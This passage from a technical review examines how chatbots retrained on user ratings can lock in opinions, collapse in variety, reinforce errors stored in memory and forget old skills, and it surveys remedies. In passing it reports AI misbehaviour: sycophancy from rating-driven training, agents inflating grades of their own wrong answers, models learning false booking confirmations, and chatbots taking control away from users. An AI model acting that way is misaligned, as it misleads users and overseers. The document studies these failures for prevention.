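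The problem is double counting. A user treats the AI's report as independent information, although it already contains what the user said earlier. The user becomes more confident than the evidence justifies, and the AI then learns from that excess confidence. Let $N$ be the number of participants, including the AI. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight the AI gives to each user's estimate and $\lambda_2$ the weight each user gives to the AI's, where 1 means as much as one's own. The group locks in a wrong value when

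$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 users, setting both weights slightly above 0.1 is enough to exceed the threshold. At or below the threshold, the estimates converge to the truth.

The result shows only that the group will almost certainly miss the exact value, not that it will miss by much. Above the threshold, early evidence counts most because the loop has recycled it most often, so a group that starts with good evidence could end up close to the truth. The users in the model also never realise they are hearing their own views. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking works against lock-in, as does knowledge the AI gets from other sources.

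#### A hundred simulated people

Qiu and colleagues next set up 100 copies of GPT-4.1-Nano with opinions on contested topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the copies consulted an "authority", another copy that had read and summarised all their opinions. On all four topics, the opinions moved towards one end of the scale and stayed there.

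This shows that lock-in can happen in such a system, but the setup made it likely. The instructions told the simulated people how far to trust the authority, and the people received no new evidence about the topic. Since the same model simulated everyone, some of the convergence may reflect the model's own biases.

#### Did ChatGPT users' ideas narrow?

The third part of the study used WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 real conversations from 167,000 users over a year, during which the site switched to newer versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in users' messages and measured how varied they were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. They expected variety to decline over time, and its trend to turn downwards whenever a version trained on newer human data replaced an older one.

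The evidence for a general decline in variety was mixed. On the main measure, variety fell among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5. The evidence for a change at the version switches was stronger, since the trend turned downwards at all three switches with enough data, though at one switch only two of the six measures showed a statistically significant drop. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures indicated a decline after updates, but only two of these declines were statistically significant.

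Several things other than a feedback loop could explain these drops:

- A new version may write or refuse differently, which would change what people ask it without its having learned anyone's opinions.
- People may try particular tasks just after an update. The analysis of active users makes this less likely, because it looked for lasting changes.
- Users may have moved some tasks to another model. Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on moral and political concepts.
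- Something else may have happened around the same dates, which this kind of analysis cannot fully rule out.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI trained on these conversations. The researchers assume that WildChat users resemble ChatGPT users in general. They say they are unsure why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments, which chatbot companies are best placed to run. Until such experiments are run, the WildChat results are a reason to monitor variety but do not establish that user feedback reduced it.

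### Training on the model's own output

A model repeatedly fine-tuned on user ratings can lose variety in its answers even if users' opinions never change, because it is trained mostly on its own answers. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), which cites earlier warnings by Shumailov and colleagues (2024), attributes model collapse mainly to a gradual loss of information about the real data.

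A model can lose a rare but useful explanation by chance alone. If one answer in 1,000 uses the explanation, a random training sample of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of not containing it. A model trained only on that sample may never produce the explanation, in which case later samples of its answers won't contain it either.

Collapse happens most readily when new output replaces the old data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse no longer occurred when researchers kept the real data and added each generation of output to it. The real data still shrink as a share of the total. If a developer starts with 100,000 human-written examples and adds 100,000 generated ones per round, the human-written share is 10% after nine rounds. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites evidence that a model trained this way can end up worse than one trained only on real data,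 so generated data can do harm even without causing collapse.

#### What changes when users choose the examples

Those studies mostly concern unfiltered output, whereas in a feedback loop people favour some answers over others. Ferbach and colleagues proved that when a model trains only on users' picks, the average reward rises to the highest level available in the first model's output. The guaranteed improvement in each round is proportional to the variance of the rewards (strictly, of $e^{r}$), and the model uses up this variety as it improves, until only outputs with the top reward remain. If users give top marks to a pleasant falsehood, the model will end up producing it.

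How quickly this happens depends on how many outputs users compare. In the agreement example, if users choose between two answers and the next model trains only on their choices, agreement rises from 30% to 40%, 51% and then 62% over three rounds. If they choose among very many answers, it rises to 54%, 76% and then 90%. Agreement eventually approaches 100% in both cases.

Adding outside data limits the drift. If half of each round's training examples come from a fixed set in which 30% of answers agree, agreement levels off at about 41% instead of 100%, though this is still higher than in the fixed set. Ferbach and colleagues likewise proved that mixing in real data keeps the model within a bounded distance of that data while its average reward still rises.

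Outside data offers less protection against deliberate manipulation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) simulated malicious users who chose among generated images, and adding a limited amount of real data did not stop them.

#### When preferences change too

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, dropped the assumption that users' tastes stay fixed. In their model, tastes drift towards whatever the generator currently produces. If the generator trains only on the outputs users pick, an output with a large enough head start can displace all the others, and users come to prefer it. Which output wins depends on where the system started, so the result is weak evidence of what people originally wanted.

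With enough reference data, the system always reaches the same outcome, wherever it starts. The proof uses a very conservative bound, which requires the model's own output to make up less than a sixth of the training data. The limit is below 1% if users choose the better of two outputs 73% of the time when the outputs' rewards differ by 1. A real system might need much less reference data, but the proof does not show that a small amount is enough to make the loop stable.

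### Loops that need no training

An agent can reinforce its own errors even when its weights don't change. Some agents store past tasks with a grade for each solution, then look up similar tasks when they get a new one. If the agent gives a wrong solution a good grade, it may copy the mistake later and grade the copy well too.

*Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this first step happens. When models graded their own wrong answers to factual questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 31% of them, GPT-5.4 41% and GPT-5.4-mini 54%. Having other models check Claude's grades did not help much. Stronger judges were somewhat more accurate, but they tended to make the same mistakes as the original grader, and combining three judges did not remove these. A checker that looked up outside evidence did much better, with verdicts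 that had a correlation of 0.76 with the truth, compared with 0.29 for GPT-5.4.

The researchers then tested an agent that turned questions into database queries. With a clean memory, it would have got about 32% of tasks wrong. It accepted 76% of its wrong solutions and 90% of its correct ones. Without any feedback between rounds, the share of wrong solutions among its trusted memories would therefore be

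$$\frac{0.32 \times 0.76}{0.32 \times 0.76 + 0.68 \times 0.90} = 28\%$$

But wrong memories also led to new mistakes. For every 10 percentage points more wrong memories, the error rate was about 3.8 points higher. Including this effect gives a prediction of 45%, close to the 42% observed. Many of the wrong memories therefore seem to have come from this loop, not just from the first round of generous grading.

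To correct this, Asadolahi and colleagues looked for signs of failure that could be detected without knowing the correct answer, such as a query that crashed, returned nothing, or searched for a name that did not appear in the question. The agent then stopped treating memories of those attempts as successes. On 1,534 questions, it solved 56.9% on average, compared with 54.0% when it trusted its own grades and 52.4% with no memory. The comparison covers only two orderings of the tasks, and many chatbot answers lack such signs of failure.

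These memories contained the agent's own grades, not users' ratings. A chatbot that stored answers because users had thanked it would face a similar risk.

#### Repeating a mistake that is still on the page

An error can also reinforce itself within one conversation. When an agent makes a faulty tool call, the software usually adds both the call and the error message to the transcript and lets the model try again. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) tested whether this helps small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters.

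The models became more likely to make a call after it had failed. Among four possible calls, the probability of the one that had just failed rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards. The increase was nearly the same when a neutral acknowledgement replaced the error message, so most of it came from having the text of the call in the transcript. Telling the models not to repeat failed calls did not help.

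Deleting the failed attempt was worse, since it returned the model to the same situation that had produced the error. Replacing the call with a short description of what went wrong did help, removing about three quarters of the effect. Larger models in the same family copied less, so these results may not apply to the much larger models behind commercial chatbots. The results also concern tool calls rather than ordinary answers, but a developer could run the same test on answers that a user has called wrong.

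### What to measure from round to round

The first thing to track is answer variety. A developer can put the same set of questions to every version, collect many answers to each, and compare them with answers from the original version. Wording alone is a poor guide, because two differently phrased answers may make the same claim. Qiu and colleagues arrange concepts in a tree, with related ones on the same branch, and calculate

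$$D = 1 - \frac{\log \mathbb{E}\big[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\big]}{\log |T|}$$

where $|T|$ is the size of the tree and $|T_{uv}|$ the size of the smallest branch containing two randomly chosen concepts, $u$ and $v$. The score is 1 if the concepts are unrelated and 0 if they are identical. In a tree of 5 million concepts, if that branch always held 1% of the tree, the score would be 0.70. If it held 0.01%, the score would be 0.40.

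Variety can rise while answers get worse. In the agreement example, two random answers to the same question initially take different sides 42% of the time. This rises to 50% after the first round, then falls to 36% and 19% over the next two rounds. A developer who watched only for a decline would miss the growth in false agreement from 30% to 54% during the first round. Low variety is also desirable when a question has a single correct answer. The measure is therefore most useful for open questions, and factual ones need a separate check.

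A developer can measure error persistence by keeping a list of independently confirmed mistakes, leaving them out of the training data, and asking the model about them in several wordings after each round of training. If the share of wrong answers stays the same or rises while ratings improve, users are probably not correcting those mistakes. Some of the listed mistakes should come from audits rather than complaints, because the errors most likely to persist are the ones users don't notice.

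The same idea applies to accepted training examples and stored memories. The developer can use the model's initial success rate and the judge's error rates to calculate what share of accepted examples would be wrong if rounds did not affect one another, as in the 28% above. If the share of errors in a random sample is well above that, and the tasks and the judge have not changed, earlier errors are probably causing new ones.

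Finally, the developer should record whether the current model, an earlier version, another model or a person wrote each training example. A thumbs-up adds a human judgment to an answer, but the text still comes from the model. Answers that users have edited should be recorded separately, because a user may have changed only one word. The developer should also calculate the share of self-generated text separately for the examples that training makes more likely. Otherwise, a large archive of human writing elsewhere in the data can make that share look small even when the model wrote every rewarded answer.

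None of these studies establishes a safe share of independently written examples for a chatbot trained on user ratings. A developer can look for one by training two copies on the same ratings, giving one copy more of these examples, and comparing how much their answers vary and how persistent their errors are over several rounds.

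## Keeping old skills through repeated updates

An update can also damage skills unrelated to the ratings behind it. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on worked answers to university chemistry questions. Its accuracy on such questions rose from 32.1% to 66.2%, but its score on the instruction-following benchmark IFEval fell from 74.3% to 35.3%.

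### Why training on one task harms another

A model uses the same weights for every task, and training moves them in whatever direction lowers the loss on the examples at hand. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient for those examples, which is the direction in which their loss rises fastest, and $g_{\text{old}}$ the gradient for an older skill. A training step of size $\eta$ changes the loss on the older skill by about

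$$-\eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, the older skill improves as well. The chemistry training, for example, slightly raised the model's score on Winogrande, a test of everyday reasoning. The older skill gets worse if the gradients point in opposing directions, and nothing in the training counteracts this decline if the data contains no examples of that skill.

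Rated data tends to leave out the skills that need this protection. In a hypothetical example, users send a chatbot 1,000 coding requests and 200 medical ones. The chatbot gets 90% of the coding requests right but only half of the medical ones, and the developer trains it on the correct answers. That gives 900 coding examples and 100 medical ones, so the ratio rises from 5 to 1 in the requests to 9 to 1 in the training data. If the update raises coding accuracy to 95% and lowers medical accuracy to 45%, the same requests yield 950 coding examples and 90 medical ones in the next round. Kongsilp's customer-service models may have followed this pattern, since they got most of their lessons from airline tasks and became worse at the other tasks.

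The choice of feedback signal can skew the training mix further. In *MemoryBench*, Ai, Tang and colleagues (2025) simulated users who could like or copy an answer. On academic tasks, these users liked 257 first answers and copied 84, while on legal tasks they liked 221 and copied 737. Training on liked answers would therefore draw a similar number of examples from each subject, but training on copied answers would draw almost nine times as many from legal tasks as from academic ones.

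### Replay and its balance

Replay mixes stored earlier examples into the new training data, so that the update also trains the older skills. It takes extra computation, and the company has to keep the examples, which may include users' conversations. Ouyang and colleagues used a form of replay for InstructGPT, combining RLHF with further training on pretraining text, which reduced the drops in performance on public benchmarks.

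Replay protects only the skills that appear in the stored examples. Kongsilp replayed the 150 most recent training examples each night, or about 40 to 50 WebShop lessons. At 20 lessons a day, a lesson would drop out after two or three days. Storing only recent examples also reproduces any imbalance in recent ratings. A fixed quota for each skill stops common tasks from pushing out rare ones.

The developer can also give rare examples more weight. If each of the 100 medical examples above has a weight of 9, the medical and coding examples each have a total weight of 900. But a wrong medical label then counts as much as nine coding examples. If 5 of the medical labels are wrong, those 5 examples' share of the total weight rises from 0.5% to 2.5%.

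Large weights also make training noisier, because a few examples have so much influence. The effective sample size gives a rough measure of this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} = \frac{1{,}800^2}{900 \times 1^2 + 100 \times 9^2} = 360$$

The 1,000 weighted examples are therefore about as noisy as 360 equally weighted ones. A weight of 3 is a compromise that gives medicine a quarter of the total weight and an effective sample size of 800.

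Discarding 800 coding examples instead of weighting the medical ones would not avoid the problem, because each medical example would make up 1/200 of the training data, the same share as with a weight of 9. It is better to have an expert check the 100 medical labels before giving them extra weight, or to collect more.

A company without suitable old examples can instead train the updated model to behave more like the original on general prompts. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues tested this method, called re-invocation, after the chemistry training. It raised the model's average on six older benchmarks from 53.4 to 60.2, recovering just over half of the loss from the original model's 65.5.

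### Why on-policy training forgets less

Forgetting also depends on which model wrote the new examples. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared supervised fine-tuning on answers from outside sources with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model's own correct answers. They trained dozens of versions of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on maths, science questions or tool use, and tested them on unrelated benchmarks. At the same accuracy on the new task, the versions trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their other skills. The difference was largest in maths, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with sharp losses in other skills.

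To find out why, they trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing. They then continued training it only on whether digits were odd or even. Any even digit was a correct answer for an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one, so the network could answer "0" for a picture of a 4. They measured how well it still recognised clothing.

This leaves many equally correct solutions, some much further from the original network than others. Suppose the network originally gives "4" a probability of 50%, each of the other four even digits 5%, and the odd digits 30% in total. It can become fully correct by scaling up the even digits' probabilities in proportion until they total 100%, for a KL divergence of log(1/0.7), or about 0.36. If the training labels used "0" for every even digit, the divergence would be log(1/0.05), or about 3.0.

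On-policy training tends towards the solution closer to the starting model, because it raises the probability of correct answers the model already gives. Supervised training moves the model towards the labels, even when they are far from what it already does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal proved that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards ends at the fully correct solution closest to the starting model.

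#### KL divergence as a warning sign

The distance from the original model also predicted how much a model forgot. In the small network, KL divergence from the original model on the new task explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, regardless of the training method. In the language models it explained 71%. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal calculated the divergence by averaging over the original model's answers, but averaging over the new model's answers worked almost as well in the small network, explaining 93%.

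A developer can therefore get a warning without any examples of the older skills, but can't tell from the number which skills are at risk. The researchers do not know why a larger shift on the new task disrupts older skills, and they have not tested the relationship on the largest models.

Reinforcement learning protects old skills only through this smaller shift from the original network. When the researchers calculated the correct labels closest to the original network and used them for supervised training, the network forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. In a separate comparison on science questions, training only on the model's own correct answers preserved older skills about as well as also penalising its wrong ones. This contradicts Lai and colleagues (2025), who credited learning from wrong answers with preserving those skills.

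#### How fresh the answers must be

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For a similar gain, supervised training on correct answers the model had written before training still caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning. Generating new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced forgetting substantially and takes much less computation than generating them at every step.

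This is a reason for a company training on ratings to use reactions to the latest version of its model rather than an old log. But users won't have rated any new answers the company generates between passes, so it needs a reward model or an independent check to assess them.

Chen and colleagues also found a case where supervised training forgets less than reinforcement learning. They represented a model's knowledge as a bell curve and measured its overlap with an old and a new task. When a single curve had to cover both tasks, a gain of 0.9 on the new task reduced the overlap with the old one by 0.64 under supervised training and by 0.70 under reinforcement learning. With a separate curve for each task, the old overlap fell by 0.12 under supervised training and hardly at all under reinforcement learning. They consider the version with separate curves closer to a real language model.

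Both studies rewarded language models for answers that could be checked. If users reward false booking confirmations, on-policy training can teach the model to make them without weakening its maths skills.

### Learning from demonstrations without copying them

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but a company may have only good answers, such as corrections written by experts. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues propose self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which trains the model on these answers without making it copy them word for word. The method resembles the self-distillation from users' follow-up messages described earlier. The model first answers a request on its own. A slowly updated copy of the model, with the expert's answer in its prompt, then supplies the target token probabilities for training.

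This works because the copy, which has a demonstration in its prompt, can give the right answer while still writing much like the original model. On a tool-use task, the original model solved 42% of the examples without a demonstration and all of them with one. Its KL divergence from its usual output was 0.68 with the demonstration, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations.

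The table shows scores after training on one new task. "Old skills" is the average score on six benchmarks that were not part of the training.

| Training | Chemistry | Old skills | Tool use | Old skills | Medicine | Old skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1 | 65.5 | 42.9 | 65.5 | 30.1 | 65.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.2 | 53.4 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 35.5 | 60.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, then re-invocation | 66.0 | 60.2 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 35.6 | 62.6 |
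| SDFT | 70.2 | 64.5 | 70.6 | 65.4 | 40.2 | 65.4 |

One sizeable loss doesn't show in the averages. After SDFT on chemistry, the model's IFEval score fell from 74.3 to 66.8, while its coding score rose from 65.8 to 68.9. A company whose users need the model to follow instructions exactly would notice the drop.

When the researchers used SDFT to train one model on all three tasks in turn, the model maintained its performance on earlier tasks while learning the next. With supervised fine-tuning, performance on each task dropped once training moved on to another.

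SDFT also helped Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before answering, learn from medical answers that contained no such reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning shortened the model's output by 29% and cut its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%, while SDFT raised it to 43.7%. This matters for user feedback because a correction typically contains the right answer but not the steps that lead to it.

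SDFT takes about 2.5 times the computation of supervised fine-tuning and four times as long. It also requires a model that can learn from an example in its prompt. On chemistry questions, SDFT did worse than supervised fine-tuning when the model had 3 billion parameters, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. The trained model sometimes learned to use phrases such as "Based on the text..." when there was no text to refer to.

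A frozen copy of the model was stable but limited what the model could learn, while using the current model itself let small random changes grow until training failed. The slowly updated copy avoided both problems. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues used expert demonstrations and left noisy user conversations to future work, so their results don't show how the method handles mistaken corrections.

### Penalties, adapters and sparse updates

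A developer can also directly limit how far the model moves from its starting point. The usual KL penalty needs a reference model in memory during training, and it measures movement only on the requests in the training data. If those requests are about coding, the penalty doesn't directly protect medical answers. Chen and colleagues trained models by reinforcement learning with the penalty's weight, β, set to 0.05 and with no penalty. The balance between learning and forgetting was similar in both cases, except for Llama models on an instruction-following task. The penalty is still useful against over-optimisation, but it does not explain why models forget less with reinforcement learning.

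Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that matter most for older skills:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \frac{c}{2} \sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

Here $\theta_i^{*}$ is a weight's value before the update, $c$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $F_i$, the Fisher information, estimates how strongly the weight affects the model's answers on the older tasks. Moving a weight by 0.2 adds $0.2c$ to the penalty if $F_i$ is 10, but only $0.002c$ if $F_i$ is 0.1. The method stores two extra numbers for every weight. It also needs examples of the older skills to estimate $F_i$, so it can fail to protect a skill that the examples leave out.

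The evidence for relying on weight changes is weak. In the digit experiment, weight changes measured in this way explained 58% of the variation in forgetting, far less than KL divergence did. Some small changes caused forgetting, while some large ones didn't. But Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal did not train with the penalty, so they tested how well weight change predicts forgetting, not whether the penalty prevents it.

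Kongsilp cites research in which models trained with LoRA adapters learned less but also forgot less than fully fine-tuned models. But an active adapter can still change the model's answers on every subject. Training a separate adapter for each skill can confine the damage, but the system then has to choose the right adapter for each request.

Earlier research had found that reinforcement learning changes only a few of a model's weights, which could have explained why it forgets less. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal traced this sparsity to rounding. They had stored the weights in bfloat16, a number format so coarse that a weight of 1 plus an update of 0.001 rounds back to 1. When they used a more precise format, the same training changed weights throughout the model, and performance was identical.

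### Starting again from a clean model

Small losses of skill can add up when each update starts from the previously updated model. To prevent this, a developer can train a clean starting model on the accumulated data, as Wolf and colleagues did when they restarted their language model in every round. A training run can still cause forgetting, but the forgetting doesn't carry over to the next run.

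Restarting training on all the data so far takes more computation as the archive grows. If each of 20 rounds adds 10,000 examples, ordinary updates process 200,000 examples in total. Restarting every round processes 2.1 million, while restarting every fifth round processes 660,000.

Restarting also makes the archive off-policy, because later versions of the model wrote most of the answers in it, so supervised training on those answers could cause more forgetting. Wolf and colleagues' approach reduces this problem because it trains only the reward model on the old data.

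### Leaving the weights alone

Feedback stored as text cannot cause forgetting, because the weights stay the same. Ai and colleagues tested this approach on 11 datasets of general, academic and legal tasks in English and Chinese. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters answered the tasks, and a larger one simulated users who commented on the answers. The system looked up relevant comments when given new tasks.

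None of the three specialised memory systems tested consistently beat a simple search through old conversations, and one usually needed more than 17 seconds to store the material for each case. Simple search also had mixed results, and irrelevant notes can make answers worse. Keyword search over individual messages raised the legal score from 0.464 to 0.501 but lowered the general score from 0.652 to 0.572 (higher is better).

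Ai and colleagues also trained LoRA adapters on liked answers. The academic score rose from 0.715 to 0.719 and the legal score from 0.464 to 0.483. They tested each adapter on the subject it had trained on, so these small gains don't measure forgetting. The simulated users also had reference answers or grading criteria for many tasks, which real users lack, so likes from real users would probably be less reliable.

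### Errors survive along with skills

All these methods preserve what the model does, whether it is right or wrong. Before training, the Qwen2.5 model in the SDFT experiments scored 47.9 on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. After SDFT it scored between 46.5 and 47.3. It kept most of its knowledge on this test, but overall it was no better at avoiding misconceptions.

Methods that preserve old skills can also preserve errors from earlier rounds. Replay repeats these errors if the store contains wrong answers, and a weight penalty protects the weights that produce them. Keeping the new model close to a recent reference model pulls it back towards the reference model's mistakes. Before choosing what to preserve, the developer should remove known errors from the replay store and add checked corrections. If an error came from user ratings, the clean starting model should predate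 those ratings.

### Choosing a method

The table is a starting point based on experiments with small and medium-sized models. It is a judgment, because none of these experiments followed real users' ratings over many rounds.

| Situation | Try first | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The feedback concerns one user or a fact that may change | Store it as text | Searching, and irrelevant notes in the prompt |
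| The model sometimes answers well, and a reliable check can recognise those answers | On-policy training | Writing and scoring new answers |
| Experts have written good answers, and the model learns well from examples in its prompt | SDFT | About 2.5 times the computation of supervised fine-tuning |
| A known skill is declining, and checked examples of it exist | Replay with a quota for each skill | Storage, computation and label checks |
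| A skill is declining, but no examples of it exist | Re-invocation with general prompts | A further training stage |
| Earlier rounds have taught errors or caused losses on many skills | Restart from a clean model | Retraining on a cleaned archive |

Weight penalties are worth trying when the company must delete old examples but can first use them to estimate which weights matter. Several methods can be combined, such as on-policy training with a small replay store.

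Whichever of these the developer chooses, they need a test set for skills that receive no feedback. They can list the skills the model should have, count the training examples for each, and start with those that have few or none. These might include medical questions, less common languages, long documents, exact formatting and the refusal of dangerous requests. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets in their tests because fine-tuning often erodes safety behaviour. Someone must check the answers to the test questions independently of user ratings, and the developer must keep the questions out of the training data and the replay store.

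Each skill needs its own score and its own limit on how far it may fall, since an average can hide a loss like the one on IFEval. Each test also needs enough questions. If two versions get different results on 10% of the questions, about 430 questions are needed to distinguish a 3-point drop from chance. As with growing agreement, each new version should be compared with the original model as well as the previous version, so that small losses in each round don't add up unnoticed.

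## Giving people control over what the loop learns

Comparing versions shows how a model has changed, but someone has to decide which changes are improvements. If the developer relies on total user ratings, that decision depends on who rates, what they can check and how they feel at the time.

### A written standard above the ratings

A developer can write down how the model should behave and refuse to let ratings override it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document of this kind, gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Only OpenAI sets the top two, which neither developers nor users can override. Developers' instructions come next, then users', and finally guidelines, which context can override even without an explicit instruction. If a user asks the model to talk like a pirate, for example, the model can drop the guideline against swearing.

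OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that tone and style are guidelines, while truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that only an explicit instruction can change. These levels govern how a model treats instructions in a conversation, but a developer could apply this distinction to training too. Ratings could then teach the model to write shorter or warmer answers but not to accept false claims, because a thumbs-up isn't an explicit instruction.

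The standard outranks ratings only if the training method enforces that priority. If a developer subtracts 1 point from the reward of any answer that breaks the standard, but users like such an answer enough to add 1.5 points, training will still favour it. If the developer instead excludes answers that break the standard from the positive examples, high ratings can't bring them back. Exclusion requires a reliable check for such answers, which is hard to build. When Williams and colleagues filtered conversations using a set of written principles, some harmful ones still got through.

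OpenAI's experience shows that having a standard is not enough. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company starts from the principles in the Spec and uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to teach models how to apply them. The GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025 still became too agreeable, because OpenAI gave too much weight to short-term feedback. OpenAI now says it treats training that contradicts the Spec as a serious bug, which it fixes by changing either the model's behaviour or the Spec. Changing the Spec could let ratings rewrite the standard indirectly, but because the Spec is public, people can see the change.

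#### Who writes the standard?

A company can ask the public what the standard should contain. In an early attempt in 2023, called Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans help draft principles for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a model on those principles.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Without reading the Spec, each person reviewed 5 to 20 requests on subjects where people's values differ, ranked four possible answers to each and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, and disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Spec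 matches people's views, because the reasoning model had already learned from data about human preferences.

To turn the disagreements into proposed changes, OpenAI had a reasoning model search the rankings for patterns and a researcher read people's explanations. The researcher noticed something the automated search missed, that participants would want the chatbot to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent. However, reading explanations doesn't scale to large numbers of participants. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing others and rejecting the rest. It did not show participants the final wording.

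Rankings also don't show people's reasons. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) used the same study to collect criteria for a good answer, which participants rated from −10 to 10. The full dataset has about 15,000 criteria for 986 requests, and some conflict. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion was to include Islamic context, and another was to avoid religious commentary unless the user asked for it. A condensed version of the dataset keeps up to four compatible criteria per request and includes neither of these. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the condensed version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

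To score an answer on the full set, they multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, then add up the results for the criteria the answer meets. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average adds 10 points, the same as one that a single participant wrote and rated 10. In a follow-up with 982 people, participants preferred the higher-scoring answer slightly more than 60% of the time. Such criteria are more useful for showing why people disagree than for settling the disagreement.

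### Spending scarce expert judgment

Written rules don't settle whether a particular answer follows them, and experts can check only a small share of answers. In an invented example, users rate 10,000 answers in a week and experts have time to check 200. The user's rating contradicts the reward model's score in 500 cases, and 200 of those ratings are wrong. Another 380 ratings are wrong among the remaining 9,500.

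If the experts check 100 disputed cases and 100 random ones, they will find about 40 wrong ratings in the first group and 6 in the second. But experts who checked only disputed cases would never see the 380 cases in which the user and the reward model made the same mistake, which are about two thirds of all the errors. They might also conclude that 40% of ratings are wrong, when the true figure is 5.8%. The developer needs the random sample to estimate the error rate and the disputed cases to find specific problems quickly.

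#### Refreshing the reward model

Expert judgments also go out of date, because the main model starts to write answers unlike those the reward model learned from. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, derive a rough condition for when training on the reward model's scores still helps. One training step changes the average score an expert would give by about

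$$\Delta J \approx \eta\; \mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{expert}}(x,y)\, A(x,y)\big]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $A$ is how far the reward model scores an answer above or below its average for that request. Suppose an expert would give two answers 60 and 40 points. If the reward model puts the first 1 point above average and the second 1 point below, the expected value is (60 − 40)/2 = 10, and training helps. If it reverses them, the value is −10 and training does harm.

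Ye and Benton tested how many expert judgments it takes to keep a reward model useful. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI safety experiments. Each reward model was built on the same model that did the writing. After a period of training, a stronger model acting as the expert (Claude Opus 4.1 for the stories and Opus 4.5 for the plans) commented on and scored new answers. The researchers then updated the reward model and continued training.

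For comparison, they also had the expert score every answer during training, which took on the order of 100,000 judgments. The table shows how much of the resulting improvement each method that used fewer expert judgments achieved.

| Reward model | Stories (Qwen3-8B) | Research plans (Haiku 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated, stopped at its best point | 8% | 39% |
| Updated through a written grading guide in its prompt | Up to 35%, with 50 times fewer judgments | About 35%, with 30 times fewer |
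| Fine-tuned on the expert's comments and scores | About 80% with up to 20 times fewer, or 100% with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

The experts' comments mattered more than their scores. A reward model trained only on scores failed within 200 training steps after every update, while one trained only on comments did as well as one trained on both. A company that asks experts only for scores is therefore probably wasting much of their effort.

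Ye and Benton found that choosing cases that were difficult for the reward model, or on which it disagreed with the expert, worked no better than choosing at random. But they tested this only for reward models updated through their prompts, which had room for 5 to 10 examples. The result doesn't show that disputed cases are useless for fine-tuning, and it has no bearing on their value in an audit.

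Even with these savings, people would still have a lot of work to do. The fine-tuning setup that needed the fewest judgments for stories used 3,000 at the start and 1,500 for each update. At ten minutes per judgment, that would take 500 hours at the start and 250 hours per update. Human experts may also disagree with one another more than a model disagrees with itself. The study showed that a weaker model can learn a stronger model's judgment from fewer judgments, though on only two tasks and with one or two runs per method. It has not yet shown that a model can learn a person's judgment this way.

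### Asking again after the consequences

People can judge some advice only after acting on it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, for signs that the chatbot might be taking control away from people in ways they would regret. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe signs of this. The paper notes that this could reflect the weakness of short-term ratings or a lasting wish to let someone else decide. Asking the same people again weeks later would help distinguish the two.

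Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested the effect of later ratings in a simulated shop. A customer with one requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, asked a chatbot about three products and then bought one or none. Only the chatbot could see all the products' features. Liang and colleagues defined the customer's true benefit as 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that failed the requirement. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. Someone who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable product cost $400 would score 0.8.

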